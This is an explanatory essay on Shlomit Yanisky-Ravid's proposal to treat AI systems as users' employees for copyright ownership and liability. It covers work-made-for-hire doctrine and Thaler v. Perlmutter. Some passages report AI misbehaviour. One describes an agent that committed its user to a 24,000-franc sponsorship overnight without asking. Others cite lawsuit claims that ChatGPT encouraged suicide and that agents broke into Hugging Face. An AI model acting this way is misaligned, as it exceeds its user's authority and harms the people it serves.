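# Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid on authorship and accountability for works made by autonomous AI

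## The question and the copyright law behind it

Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid is an Israeli law professor who studies how copyright and patent law apply when an AI system, rather than a person, creates a work or an invention. Her best-known proposal, from *Generating Rembrandt* (2017), is that whoever uses an autonomous AI system should own what it generates and be liable for the harm it does, as an employer is for an employee's work. Copyright belongs first to a work's author, and US law recognizes only humans as authors. An autonomous work is a text, image, piece of music or other work whose creative content comes from an AI system rather than a person's choices. It therefore seems to have no author, so it is unclear who may sell it and who should pay if it infringes someone else's rights.

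Yanisky-Ravid is primarily a law professor at Ono Academic College in Israel. The college's staff page, *Prof. Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid*, lists labour law first among her teaching subjects, which may help explain why she applied an employment rule to machines. She became a fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project in 2011 and a visiting professor at Fordham Law School in New York in 2012. The American Law Institute's *Professor Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid* lists both posts as current, but Fordham University's law directory did not include her in July 2026, so the Fordham appointment may have ended. *Generating Rembrandt* won the Michigan State Law Review's 2017 Visionary Article award, according to Fordham Law. In 2018 she published an article with Luis Antonio Velez-Hernandez on originality in robot art, and *When Artificial Intelligence Systems Produce Inventions* with Xiaoqiong (Jackie)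 Liu. In 2019 she published *Equality and Privacy by Design*, with Sean Hallisey, on bias that enters through training data, and *From the Myth of Babel to Google Translate*, with Cynthia Martens, on translation systems. She has since written amicus briefs (written arguments to a court from someone who is not a party to the case) about the AI system DABUS and an AI-generated picture, according to SHRM's conference biography, *Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid, Ph.D*.

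### The Next Rembrandt

The Rembrandt in the paper's title is a portrait that the Dutch bank ING and its advertising agency, J. Walter Thompson, unveiled in Amsterdam in April 2016. Their team analysed 3D scans and digital files of all 346 of Rembrandt's paintings, and used more than 18 months and 150 gigabytes of rendered graphics to make the portrait, according to the press release in ArtfixDaily's *A 'New Rembrandt' is Revealed in Amsterdam*. (Yanisky-Ravid rounds the number of paintings to 350.) Software identified the typical geometry of Rembrandt's faces, generated new facial features from it, and assembled them in his proportions. A 3D printer then built up the surface to look like paint. The agency's awards entry on Love the Work (2016) called data "the painter" and technology "the brush".

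That slogan describes a legal difficulty. Harvard's *The Next Rembrandt* puts the number of data scientists, developers and other specialists on the project at about 20, and none of them drew the nose. In *Generating Rembrandt*, reprinted in full in The Trademark Reporter's *Artificial Intelligence Issue* (2024), this difficulty leads Yanisky-Ravid to two questions. Who owns such a work, and so may license it, collect the royalties and stop others from copying it? And who is accountable if it infringes another artist's copyright or does other harm? The second question is more unusual for a copyright article. She worries about a system that produces a counterfeit on its own, with no human to blame, and she hopes that an answer for paintings will also apply to autonomous cars and weapons.

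The portrait is a less clear example than the slogan suggests, because human choices went into it. People tagged the data and decided what the picture should show. According to All3DP's *Technology Creates New 3D Printed Rembrandt*, the computer was instructed to produce a portrait of a white man aged between 30 and 40, with facial hair, black clothes, a white collar and a hat, facing right. A patron who gave a human portraitist those instructions would not normally become the author of the portrait, so the instructions don't settle who the author is.

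Her other main example, e-David, has a similar problem. It is a painting robot from the University of Konstanz in Germany, with an arm, five brushes and a camera. It takes photographs, paints from them, and uses visual feedback from the canvas to determine which strokes and colours to add. In her introduction, Yanisky-Ravid says it makes "autonomous and unpredictable decisions". About sixty pages later, she calls it "quasi-AI" because its makers had to program its creative faculties directly, and she thinks existing law probably protects its paintings. By her own account, then, the robot that opens the article is not an example of the problem the article sets out to solve. That problem arises with a system that learns. She calls such a system "hypothetical" at one point, although a footnote mentions a 2017 New York exhibition of pictures made by two neural networks that had trained against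 each other.

### What makes a system autonomous

e-David and the real case differ in the kind of software they involve. An expert system applies rules to a store of knowledge, and people have written both. If it composes a tune, one can in principle trace each note to a rule that somebody wrote. Yanisky-Ravid concludes that an expert system is a tool of human creativity, like a brush, and that copyright law can accommodate it.

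A neural network is a mass of small connected units, each of which responds more or less strongly to its input. Developers give it many examples, often with the right answers attached, rather than writing its rules. A training procedure then changes the strength of the connections until the outputs are good. Yanisky-Ravid loosely describes this as trying random outputs until one works, but in most training the procedure calculates which way to adjust each connection. The resulting patterns may be ones that no programmer put there or can explain. In her example, developers expose a system to many songs, and it finds connections between them that the programmer never knew about and uses those to generate new songs. She argues that the creative content then no longer comes from any human intervention, and that the programmer has no more claim to the song than an artist's mother has to her child's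 painting or a piano maker has to a melody.

Yanisky-Ravid calls the period in which such systems do ordinary work the 3A era, for automated, autonomous and advanced technology. Other scholars still use the label, as Moldawer (2026) does in *The Time Is Out of Joint* for the tools behind general AI.

Yanisky-Ravid lists ten features of AI systems that matter for the law, and concedes that they overlap. Half of them describe any competent optimising software, which pursues a goal, takes in outside data, weighs alternatives, acts rationally on the information it has, and does all this fast. A chess program does the same, and no theory of authorship depends on it. Creativity, the first feature on her list, is closer to the conclusion she wants than to a premise, since she defines it as the ability to produce entirely new and original works.

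Yanisky-Ravid's later argument relies mainly on the remaining features. Autonomy means that the system completes a high-level task without outside intervention, so no human operator makes the creative decisions. Because the results are unpredictable, the programmers cannot claim to have had the picture in mind when they wrote the code. The system also keeps learning from new data and evolving after they have finished, so its output becomes further removed from their work over time. For these reasons, she thinks the causal link from programmer to painting is too weak to support ownership.

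Some of the vocabulary is stronger than the systems of 2017 justified. Yanisky-Ravid puts "free choice" in scare quotes and uses it to mean choosing between alternatives to reach the best outcome, which a car's navigation system also does. She is also less sure about creativity by the end of the article. She allows that what a neural network does may not be creativity in the legal sense, and doubts that the network would understand what it was depicting.

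Today's generative models fit most of the description much better than e-David did. Williamson (2026) observes in *AI and Copyright* that someone who asks ChatGPT for a short story, a graphic or a song gets what looks like an original work within seconds. The same request can produce a different picture each time, and the developers could not have foreseen any of them. AI agents are more autonomous still, since they take a goal and carry out a long series of steps towards it without a person approving each one. The models fit less well on evolution after release, because developers usually fix a model's connections before they release it. Until they train a new version, what changes is mostly the information it looks up or stores. Yanisky-Ravid's argument probably survives this, since it relies mostly on unpredictability. The user's role is a bigger complication, because a person who rewrites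 a prompt thirty times and keeps one image in fifty has made many choices, and the result may not be an autonomous work at all.

### Authors and originality

The US Constitution lets Congress give "Authors and Inventors" exclusive rights for limited times. Section 102 of the Copyright Act protects original works of authorship fixed in a tangible medium, such as a canvas, a page or a computer file. Congress did not define "author", but the Supreme Court's general rule is that the author is the party who actually creates the work.

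The leading case on originality is *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), in which Feist had copied listings from Rural's white pages telephone directory. The Court held that a work must originate with its author, meaning the author did not copy it, and must have "at least some minimal degree of creativity". Names and numbers in alphabetical order did not meet the creativity requirement, however much labour had gone into collecting them.

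Copyright law sets a low bar for originality and does not require novelty. Two photographers who independently take near-identical pictures of a bridge each have an original work. Yanisky-Ravid writes at one point that an original work is "new or novel", which is stricter than the law, though she quotes Congress two pages later to the effect that novelty is not required. The error does not affect her main example, The Next Rembrandt. She thinks it is probably original because it imitates a style, which copyright does not protect, and reproduces no particular painting. In the article with Velez-Hernandez, she prefers a formal, objective test of originality to a subjective one. If courts applied such a test to the finished work rather than the mind behind it, a machine's output could pass as easily as a person's.

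Yanisky-Ravid has more difficulty with the creativity requirement. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings, a federal appeals court remarked that a copyist's bad eyesight, or a start at a clap of thunder, might produce enough variation for copyright. If accidental variation is enough, variation produced by an algorithm surely is too. *Feist* seems to require something more, and Yanisky-Ravid leaves two readings open. The Court may only have wanted to stop people from claiming copyright in plain facts, in which case the ruling poses no obstacle to AI-generated art. Or it may have had in mind an aesthetic sensibility that belongs to living creatures. The first reading fits the facts of the case, which concerned a phone book, but the Court derived its rule from the Constitution's grant to "authors", so it is hard to limit the rule to phone books.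 *Thaler v. Perlmutter* addressed the separate question of whether an author must be human.

Under section 201(a) of the Act, copyright "vests initially in the author or authors of the work", and joint authors own it together. The author can then sell or license it, and every later owner's title traces back to the author. A work with no author has no first owner and no copyright to transfer, so Yanisky-Ravid can't solve her problem just by telling the parties to write a contract.

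### Work made for hire

US law already has one large exception to the rule that the creator is the author. The legal author of a work made for hire is the employer or, in certain cases, the person who commissioned it. Section 101 provides two ways for a work to qualify as made for hire.

The first covers a work that an employee prepares within the scope of the job. The second covers a work that someone specially orders or commissions, and it has two further conditions. The work must be for one of nine uses, most of them in publishing:

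- part of a film or similar production
- a contribution to a collective work, such as a magazine
- a compilation
- an atlas
- a translation
- a supplement to another author's work, such as a foreword or an index
- a text for teaching
- a test
- the answers to a test

The parties must also expressly agree, in a written document they both sign, that the work is made for hire. A stand-alone portrait is not on the list.

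Under section 201(b), the employer or commissioning party of a work made for hire counts as the author for the purposes of the Act and owns all the rights in the copyright, unless the parties have expressly agreed otherwise in a signed document. A commissioned work can become a work made for hire only with a signed agreement. An employee's work has that status automatically, and a signed agreement can change only who owns the copyright.

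When a newspaper's staff journalist writes a report for the next day's edition, the newspaper is the author from the moment the report exists, and the journalist has no copyright to transfer. A novel that the same journalist writes at weekends falls outside the job and belongs to the journalist. If a freelancer writes the report, the freelancer is the author unless both sides have signed an agreement that it is a work made for hire. They can make such an agreement because a newspaper is a collective work.

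Work-for-hire status affects more than who gets the money. Copyright in a work made for hire lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first, instead of the author's life plus 70 years. The person who made the work has no moral rights under the Act, such as the right to credit, and cannot use the provisions that let authors take back rights they signed away.

Much therefore depends on who counts as an employee, a term the Act does not define. The Supreme Court supplied the test in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). A Washington group that campaigned for homeless people had hired the sculptor James Earl Reid to make a Nativity scene with a homeless family, and both sides later claimed the copyright. They had signed no agreement and sculpture was not among the nine categories, so the group could be the sole author only if Reid had been its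 employee.

The Court held that "employee" takes its meaning from the general common law of agency, the body of rules on when one person acts for another. Yanisky-Ravid follows the Copyright Office in sorting the Court's factors into three groups. The first is control over the work, including who decides how and where it is done and whose tools are used. The second is control over the worker, including working hours, further assignments and the hiring of assistants. The third is the employer's own circumstances, such as whether it is in the business of producing such works and whether it provides employee benefits. No single factor is decisive, and the Court did not say which must be present.

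Reid was an independent contractor who had used his own tools in his own studio for less than two months, with no benefits and no duty to take on other work. The Court acknowledged that the group had directed him closely enough to get the sculpture it wanted, but held that control over the details of the product did not by itself make him an employee. The same reasoning would count against a user who claims to be an AI system's employer because they typed detailed instructions into it. A program also has no wages or working hours for a court to examine, and it cannot sign the agreement required for a commissioned work.

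## Why the user should own the work and answer for it

A program does not fit the existing rules on employees and commissions, so Yanisky-Ravid wants new legislation. Under her AI work-made-for-hire model, the law would treat an AI system as a creative employee or contractor of its user, meaning the person, firm or state that operates it and benefits from it. The user would own the work and be liable for it, and she argues against giving either ownership or liability to the programmers. She chooses the user largely by elimination, after rejecting the system itself and then its makers. Her argument begins with a claim about what owners owe to other people.

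### Ownership as a source of duties

Yanisky-Ravid follows the property scholars Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller, who hold that an owner may keep others out but must also respect other people's rights when using the property. For example, a landlord who collects rent must also repair the stairs. Yanisky-Ravid calls this duty accountability. In copyright, it means that whoever collects the royalties on a machine's painting should answer for it if the painting copies another artist's work.

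Yanisky-Ravid's premise that owners have duties is not enough, because many duties fall on people who are not owners, such as a tenant who floods the flat below. She also has to show that making someone the owner is a good way to make them careful. She says that ownership "might be the most efficient tool" for getting someone to control an AI system, but she offers no evidence that it is.

She worries most that people will lose control of AI systems, including systems that act together "behind our backs". She follows the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argues that there is no little person with good or bad intentions inside a robot, and that the law should govern the people who use robots to exercise power over others.

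### Why the system should not be the owner

Yanisky-Ravid considers two ways to make the AI system itself a legal person. The first compares it to a human being. She quotes the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, who thinks our history of denying rights to some humans should make us more willing to recognise robots. The second compares it to a company, which is not human but can own property, owe money and commit crimes.

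She has some sympathy for the conclusion, and at one point writes that the owner of a work "is the entity that generated the work". Her reasons for rejecting it are mostly practical. A computer cannot sue someone who copies its picture, cannot transfer the copyright to someone who could, and needs no incentive to create pictures. She also fears that giving rights to machines would leave humans with less control. Even if AI systems one day qualified for rights and duties, she would prefer to assign them to users.

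The point about suing is weaker than it looks, because a company can't act in court on its own either. Its directors hire a lawyer, and the law could appoint someone to do the same for an AI system. The more important difference is that a company usually has assets to pay a judgment, and an AI system doesn't.

Michael Goodyear, in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2024), accepts that difficulty but still wants courts to treat the AI system as a fictitious legal person that commits the infringement. A developer or user would then be liable only for their own part in it, for example if they encouraged the infringement, or if the developer learned of it and did nothing to stop it from recurring. Goodyear uses personhood mainly as a way to hold a human liable. Unlike Yanisky-Ravid's model, however, his approach would excuse a user who had done nothing wrong.

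### Why its makers should not be the owners

The multi-player argument says that so many parties help to make an AI system that none of them is the author of its output. Yanisky-Ravid names eight candidates for ownership:

- the programmers
- the trainers or data providers
- the people who give the system feedback on its results
- the system's owner
- its operator
- the buyer of the product
- the government
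- the public

She concludes that none of the eight is entitled to the work or accountable for it.

Taken literally, this excludes her own candidate, the user, because the operator is on the list and she defines the user as whoever operates the system. She could probably reply that the list is about authorship. An employer can own an employee's song without writing any of it, so a user who isn't an author could still qualify as an employer. But a developer could qualify in the same way. Most of the "players" on the technical side usually work for one company or under contract to it, and Yanisky-Ravid acknowledges in a footnote that a single entity included all the players in The Next Rembrandt.

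Her causal argument against the programmers is better. She returns to the piano, whose designer, manufacturer and owner have no claim to a melody that someone else plays on it. She also uses the case of Naruto, an Indonesian monkey that photographed itself with the photographer David Slater's camera. The animal-rights group PETA sued on the monkey's behalf, claiming that Naruto owned the copyright. Yanisky-Ravid uses the case to illustrate that supplying the equipment does not make someone the author.

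Neither comparison shows that the user should own the work. The piano example works because the pianist is a person who chooses the notes, and no person makes those choices in an autonomous work. In the monkey case, the Copyright Office's position is that nobody can hold copyright in such a photograph, which suggests that autonomous works would also be in the public domain. That position leaves Slater without copyright, even though he looks rather like a user, since he hoped to profit from equipment that something else had operated.

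The comparisons do support a distinction between rights in software and rights in its output. Programmers, or their employers, hold copyright in the code. One could argue that they also own the output as a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one. Yanisky-Ravid rejects this where the system produces most of the output independently. She is right that copyright in a tool doesn't normally extend to what people make with it. However, she cites *Goldstein v. California* (1973) for the view that computers need significant human input to generate art, and that case was about pirated music recordings and did not discuss computers.

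### The user as employer

After ruling out the AI system and its makers, Yanisky-Ravid turns to work made for hire, where the law already treats someone other than the creator as the author. She puts the AI system in the employee's place. The employer will often be whoever tells the system what to paint or write, but may instead be whoever takes the financial risk of buying or hiring it. She doesn't say which of them counts as the employer when they are different people, as when a designer types the instructions and a client pays for the subscription.

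The rule has two exceptions. The user may also be the system's owner, where the owner is better placed to control the works. Accountability can also shift with the circumstances, because other parties may have helped cause the harm. This second exception gets only a sentence or two, but it could be very broad. For example, it might make the developer accountable if a flaw in training caused the harm.

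In The Next Rembrandt, the bank ING was the operator, so it would hold the full copyright in the portrait and answer for any harm. Yanisky-Ravid adds that ING would have to meet the existing requirements for commissioned works, including signed contracts with each member of the team, and suggests that the portrait might count as a compilation or a contribution to a collective work. Those categories don't seem to fit a single portrait, and contracts with the human team would not settle who owns what the software contributed. ING is also an easy case because it both sponsored and operated the project.

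She claims five advantages for the model. It recognises that AI systems behave creatively, encourages people to use them and sell the results, closes the gap in accountability, adapts copyright law instead of discarding it, and gives users a reason to operate systems carefully. The last advantage matters most, and it depends on whether users can prevent the harm.

She acknowledges that the output may not qualify for copyright at all, and that most of it would fall outside the nine categories of commissioned work. She also asks what happens when a system acts outside the scope of its "employment", and how the model would work in France, where creative employees keep their rights. Because the Supreme Court has read the doctrine narrowly, Congress would have to act, and she proposes that it add AI-generated works as a tenth category. Denying copyright to these works, by contrast, would probably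 need only a clarification from the courts.

She also concedes that it may not make sense to create a new legal framework just to encourage people to use creative machines, which weakens the ownership half of her proposal. A record company has to find musicians, develop them over months and pay for a studio before it has a song to sell, while a user only has to buy the machine and supply it with materials. That leaves accountability as the main reason for adopting the model.

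Accountability also distinguishes her version from earlier ones. She cites Pamela Samuelson, who argued in 1985 that giving rights to a program's user was the best practical solution, and Robert Denicola, who argued in 2016 that a user who initiates a computer-generated work should be its author. Bridy (2016), in *The Evolution of Authorship*, had already looked to work made for hire, so Yanisky-Ravid overstates her originality when she writes that nobody had "seriously considered" solutions within copyright law.

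Others have since used the same doctrine for different purposes. Lim's *AI & IP* (2019) calls it a pragmatic vehicle for the commercial interests best placed to encourage investment. Hristov would reinterpret "employee" and "employer" so that authorship goes to AI programmers and owners. The doctrine gives the work to the employer but does not determine which of these parties is the employer.

### Whether ownership does any work

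Work made for hire decides who the author is but does not make anyone liable. A newspaper is liable for a staff journalist's libel under separate rules on employers' liability, and would be even if the journalist had kept the copyright. Yanisky-Ravid conflates the two sets of rules by treating responsibility for the creator's infringements as an outcome of work made for hire.

Contractors show most clearly that one party can own a work while another is liable for wrongs committed in making it. A magazine can own a freelancer's article as a work made for hire, yet a client is not generally liable for wrongs that an independent contractor commits in doing the job. Yanisky-Ravid describes the AI system as an employee or a contractor almost interchangeably, and compares a system acting autonomously to a contractor. On ordinary principles, that comparison would mean the user is not liable for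 the system's wrongs.

Her best reply is that the model is a proposal for legislation, and Congress could enact ownership and liability together. The user would then get ownership in return for accepting the risk, and ownership would identify a defendant. This is a reasonable bargain, but Congress could also impose the liability alone. California has already done something similar. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the state's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence, and this rule does not depend on who owns the output. Yanisky-Ravid accepts that accountability need not be connected to ownership, since the works might be in the public domain.

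The same weakness affects her extension of the model to tort and criminal law. She argues that because AI software is subject to copyright, a copyright model may also be useful for accidents involving autonomous cars. But a car crash produces no work for anyone to own, and copyright in the car's software does not determine who should compensate a pedestrian. The model is even harder to apply to criminal law, because most serious offences require a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that even ordinary negligence is difficult to establish against users, since an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt and the user may foresee few of them.

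### Users or developers

Yanisky-Ravid excuses programmers mainly because they can't predict what a system will paint. If they can't, a user who knows much less about the system probably can't either. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argue that this unpredictability makes employers' liability a poor fit for AI agents. Employers' liability assumes that the employer controls the worker, and that the worker is a legal person who can act for someone else. They worry that the user will become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a human who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled.

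The reply is that a user can control what happens to the output without being able to predict it. A magazine editor cannot know what a staff cartoonist will draw, but can look at the cartoon before printing it. This argument works well for pictures, songs and articles, which were Yanisky-Ravid's subject, but less well for agents that act without showing anyone the result first.

Yao gives an example that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

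Yanisky-Ravid's model would presumably make Heyneman responsible for the whole commitment, while Yao generally would not. The legal test for employment, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also puts it, is control over how the work is done, and someone who only sets a goal is more like an independent contractor's client. Yao would first hold responsible whoever let the agent make large commitments without asking, usually the developer or the business that deployed it. A user who had knowingly given the agent blanket power to sign contracts would share the blame.

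Yao also answers Yanisky-Ravid's open question about a system that acts outside its "employment". The law calls an employee's complete departure from the job a frolic, and the employer is not liable for it. When an AI agent abandons the user's goal in this way, Yao would make the developer strictly liable for a defective product. The analogy is incomplete because the victim of a human employee or contractor can sue that person, but nobody can sue an AI agent. Making the developer liable in the agent's place is a policy choice, though a defensible one.

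Developers can often prevent harm more easily than users. They can filter training data, block certain outputs and make an agent ask before it spends money, and one correction protects every customer. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when a developer builds a high-risk system, the system's later infringements are the risk the developer created, so its autonomy does not free the developer from liability. But Goodyear points out that a provider can't evaluate every possible prompt in advance, and that automatic liability could keep new companies out of the market. Users also know things developers do not, such as whether a picture is for a bedroom wall or a national campaign.

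Strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault, is the obvious way to hold developers responsible. Yanisky-Ravid dismisses it in one sentence, arguing that imposing it on individuals would be "unjust and inefficient" because AI systems are autonomous, creative and unpredictable. Her own model seems open to the same objection. It treats users as employers, and an employer is strictly liable for an employee, even if the employer supervised carefully. Her users would therefore pay, without fault, for output they could not predict.

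Yanisky-Ravid could answer that users also get the profits, so it is fair for them to bear the losses. That is persuasive for a firm that sells thousands of AI-generated pictures, but much less so for someone making a birthday card. The argument also applies to developers, who profit from the same pictures through subscriptions.

European law has moved liability towards developers. Under a revised directive that member states must put into national law by December 2026, a producer is strictly liable for defective software, including defects that arise as an AI system learns after release, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Mukherjee and Chang suggest strict liability for developers of certain high-risk agents and negligence liability for users who misuse them in foreseeable ways. They also suggest that organisations deploying agents might take broader responsibility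 for the results. This last option is close to Yanisky-Ravid's model, except that the organisation would not get the copyright. It would address the problem identified in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), where an organisation profits from an AI system's actions but escapes liability for the harm.

US states have also sued a developer, OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The suits are untested, and they concern what OpenAI said and did, so they won't settle who is liable for AI output in general.

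They do expose a gap in the employer analogy. Many of the alleged victims are users, including people ChatGPT allegedly encouraged towards suicide or gave dangerous medical advice to. A rule that makes users answer for the system does not help those it has injured. For these cases, Yanisky-Ravid would have to rely on her exception for harm causally linked to others.

The suits also raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes. They cite OpenAI's admissions about a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Iowa's suit includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. When a company runs its own agents for its own purposes, it is accountable under both Yanisky-Ravid's model and developer liability, because it is both their user and their developer.

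### An advertisement that copies a photograph

Suppose a bakery asks an AI image generator for an advertisement showing a loaf on a windowsill at dawn. Nobody at the bakery mentions a photographer or uploads a picture. The resulting image closely copies a professional's copyrighted photograph, and the bakery publishes it without knowing this.

| Rule | Who owns the picture | Who pays the photographer |
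|---|---|---|
| AI work-made-for-hire model | The bakery, apart from the copied parts | The bakery, unless the harm has a causal link to someone else |
| Present US law | Probably nobody, though the bakery owns any text or design its staff added | The bakery for publishing it, and possibly the developer |
| Developer liability | The same as under present law | The developer, perhaps together with the bakery |

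Under Yanisky-Ravid's model, the bakery gets very little in return for the risk. The Copyright Act denies protection to any part of a work that unlawfully uses someone else's protected material, so the user's ownership is worth least when the user has to pay for infringement. The bargain makes sense only across many pictures, most of which don't infringe.

Under present law, the bakery can be held liable without being compared to an employer, because it published the picture itself and copyright infringement doesn't require intent. Its innocence could reduce the damages, which can reach $150,000 for a wilful infringement. The photographer would first have to show that the system copied the photograph rather than arriving at a similar image independently, and the developer would have much of the evidence about the system's training.

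It is less clear who is liable for generating the copy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Generative AI Is a Crisis for Copyright Law* lists three parties who might have initiated the copying: the researchers who gathered the data, the company that trained the model and the user who typed the prompt. US courts ask whose volition caused the copying, or, as one court put it, "who actually presses the button". Goodyear thinks it will be hard to show in most such cases that any human's volition caused the copying. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court in China held an AI provider liable for output that infringed the copyright in the Japanese superhero Ultraman.

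Holding the developer liable would put the cost on the company that can adjust the system and spread the expense among its customers. It would not necessarily protect the bakery, which published the picture, unless the law or a contract with the developer provided for that.

Yanisky-Ravid's model would matter more if the bakery let an agent generate and post a hundred advertisements a day without looking at them. The bakery could then argue that it had not caused any particular copy. Under her model it would still be responsible, which seems fair, since it chose to publish pictures that nobody had checked.

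## Whether a work without a human author can be owned

Yanisky-Ravid's model gives the user a copyright, which is possible only if autonomous works qualify for copyright. The main obstacle is the human-authorship requirement, the US rule that copyright protects a work only if a human being created it in the first instance. The Copyright Act does not state this rule explicitly. In 2017 its plainest statement was in the Compendium, the manual that Copyright Office staff follow when they decide whether to register a work. Yanisky-Ravid pointed out that the manual does not have the force of law, and she thought the question was still open. US courts have since decided most of it against her.

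### The case for protection

Her article with Velez-Hernandez supports part of her argument. Under its objective test of originality, the Formality-Objective Model, a court examines only the finished work, so The Next Rembrandt could qualify as original. But the Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship", and a picture can pass this test without having an author.

She turns to *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* on the question of authorship, a 1997 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It concerned a religious book that both sides believed celestial beings had written. Maaherra had copied the book and argued that, without human creativity, it had no copyright to infringe. The court remarked that the copyright laws "do not expressly require 'human' authorship", a line that supporters of AI copyright like to quote. In the next sentence, however,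 it agreed with Maaherra that copyright was not meant for the creations of divine beings, and that the book needed some human creativity to be copyrightable. It found that creativity in the way people had compiled the revelations into a single volume.

Yanisky-Ravid reports both halves of the passage, and her conclusion counts against her own position. She writes that a picture from an advanced neural network probably fails the *Maaherra* standard unless a person alters it or compiles it with others. This is a fair reading. It makes the case a reason for Congress to change the law, which is how she uses it, rather than a precedent for protecting autonomous works now.

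### Machines need no incentive

Copyright has three usual justifications. The incentive theory, which dominates in the United States, is that exclusive rights give people a reason to create works that others could otherwise copy cheaply. The labour theory, which goes back to John Locke, is that people should own the fruits of their work. The personality theory, which has more influence in continental Europe, is that a work deserves protection because it expresses its author's individuality.

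Yanisky-Ravid doubts that any of these theories supports copyright in a machine's work. A machine has no personality to express and no wish for recognition, and it needs wires and an internet connection to work, not royalties. Its programmers need a reason to write the software, but they already have copyright in the code. Copyright in the output would therefore bring the public no extra art and would make the existing art harder to enjoy. She expects people to keep buying human work for its deeper meaning, and concludes that denying protection to machine-made works is "unlikely to greatly change the existing system".

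This is a good argument, and it undercuts the premise of her own model. She tries to reconcile the argument with the model by changing what the incentive is for. A machine will paint without an incentive, but a user may need one to market the paintings, keep the system under control and answer for what it does. She also finds a small role for the labour theory, since a firm invests in the works its systems produce.

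The attempt mostly fails. Someone who has obtained a picture for almost nothing needs little encouragement to sell it. If they put real effort into choosing and arranging a set of such pictures, they can already get copyright in the arrangement, as in *Maaherra*. As for control, a copyright is worth the same to its owner whether or not they checked the output, so pressure to be careful has to come from liability. Expensive projects are the best case for her view. A sponsor hoping to recover the costs of a project like The Next Rembrandt by selling prints would want to stop rivals from selling them. But that would justify protecting only a few costly works, and her model covers everything.

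She also warns that machines will soon copy any artwork exactly, down to the signature, and so destroy the incentive to make art. That is a reason to enforce human artists' copyrights, but not to create new ones for machine output.

### A piracy case and a British statute

Two of her legal sources don't support what she takes from them. One is *Goldstein v. California* (1973), the piracy case in which the defendants challenged the California law they were convicted under. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not give the federal government all power to grant copyright. She cites the case for a point about computers, which the opinion doesn't mention. She also quotes it for the view that the authorship requirement covers "any physical rendering of the fruits of creative intellectual or aesthetic labor", but that phrase explains the word "Writings" in the Constitution, not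 authorship under the Copyright Act. The 1978 report of CONTU, a commission that advised Congress on copyright and new technology, would have been a better source for the point about computers. The report, which she quotes elsewhere, describes the computer as an "inert instrument".

The other source is section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which applies to works that a computer generates without a human author. Yanisky-Ravid first quotes its rule correctly, that the author is whoever makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Twenty-seven pages later, she writes that the copyright lies with the person "responsible for the computer's creation". If she means whoever built the computer, that is wrong, and it would favour the people she wants to exclude. Under the Act, the person who made the arrangements could be the user, the programmer or a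 firm that paid them both.

She also goes too far in writing that human authorship is "irrelevant" under the Act. In British law, the author is still generally the person who creates the work, and section 9(3) is an exception that provides a legal author where there would otherwise be none. The exception also does not clearly favour users. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games*, a dispute over a video game, the English High Court held that the author of computer-generated frames was the person who had written the program.

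Section 9(3) shows that a legislature can do roughly what she asks of Congress, but the provision remains unusual. *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning* (2021) contrasts it with the law in Spain, Germany and Australia, where only works created by humans qualify for copyright.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

The American test case began with a picture of railway tracks running into a portal of green and purple plants. An AI system called the Creativity Machine generated the picture, and Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist who had built the system, titled it "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". In May 2019 he applied to register the copyright, naming the machine as the author and himself as the owner. He described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine".

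The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no human being had created it. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, each time agreeing that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but challenging the requirement itself. He also relied on work made for hire, arguing that if companies can be authors under that rule, authors need not be human. The Office's Review Board replied that there was no contract between Thaler and his machine.

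Thaler then sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. In August 2023 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the Office and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She held that the work-made-for-hire rule presupposes that a copyright exists, and this picture had never had one. Thaler now also argued that he had directed the machine, but Howell refused to consider this because he had told the Office the opposite.

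The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld her decision on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett (2025) wrote the opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Act does not define "author", so she looked at how Congress used the word in it. The usual term of copyright depends on when the author dies. An author's widow, widower or children can inherit certain rights, owners must sign a document to transfer a copyright, and joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. Millett accepted that no single provision settles the matter, since a person without children can be an author, but she reasoned that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human. She added that the Office had formally adopted the rule in 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act and kept the word "author".

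Companies are a difficulty for this reading, since they have no children either. Millett answered that the Act says an employer is "considered the author" of a work made for hire, not that it is the author. A human first creates the work and the law then moves the authorship to the employer, so without a human there is no authorship to move. This reasoning rules out Yanisky-Ravid's model under the present Act, though she had always said the model would need new legislation.

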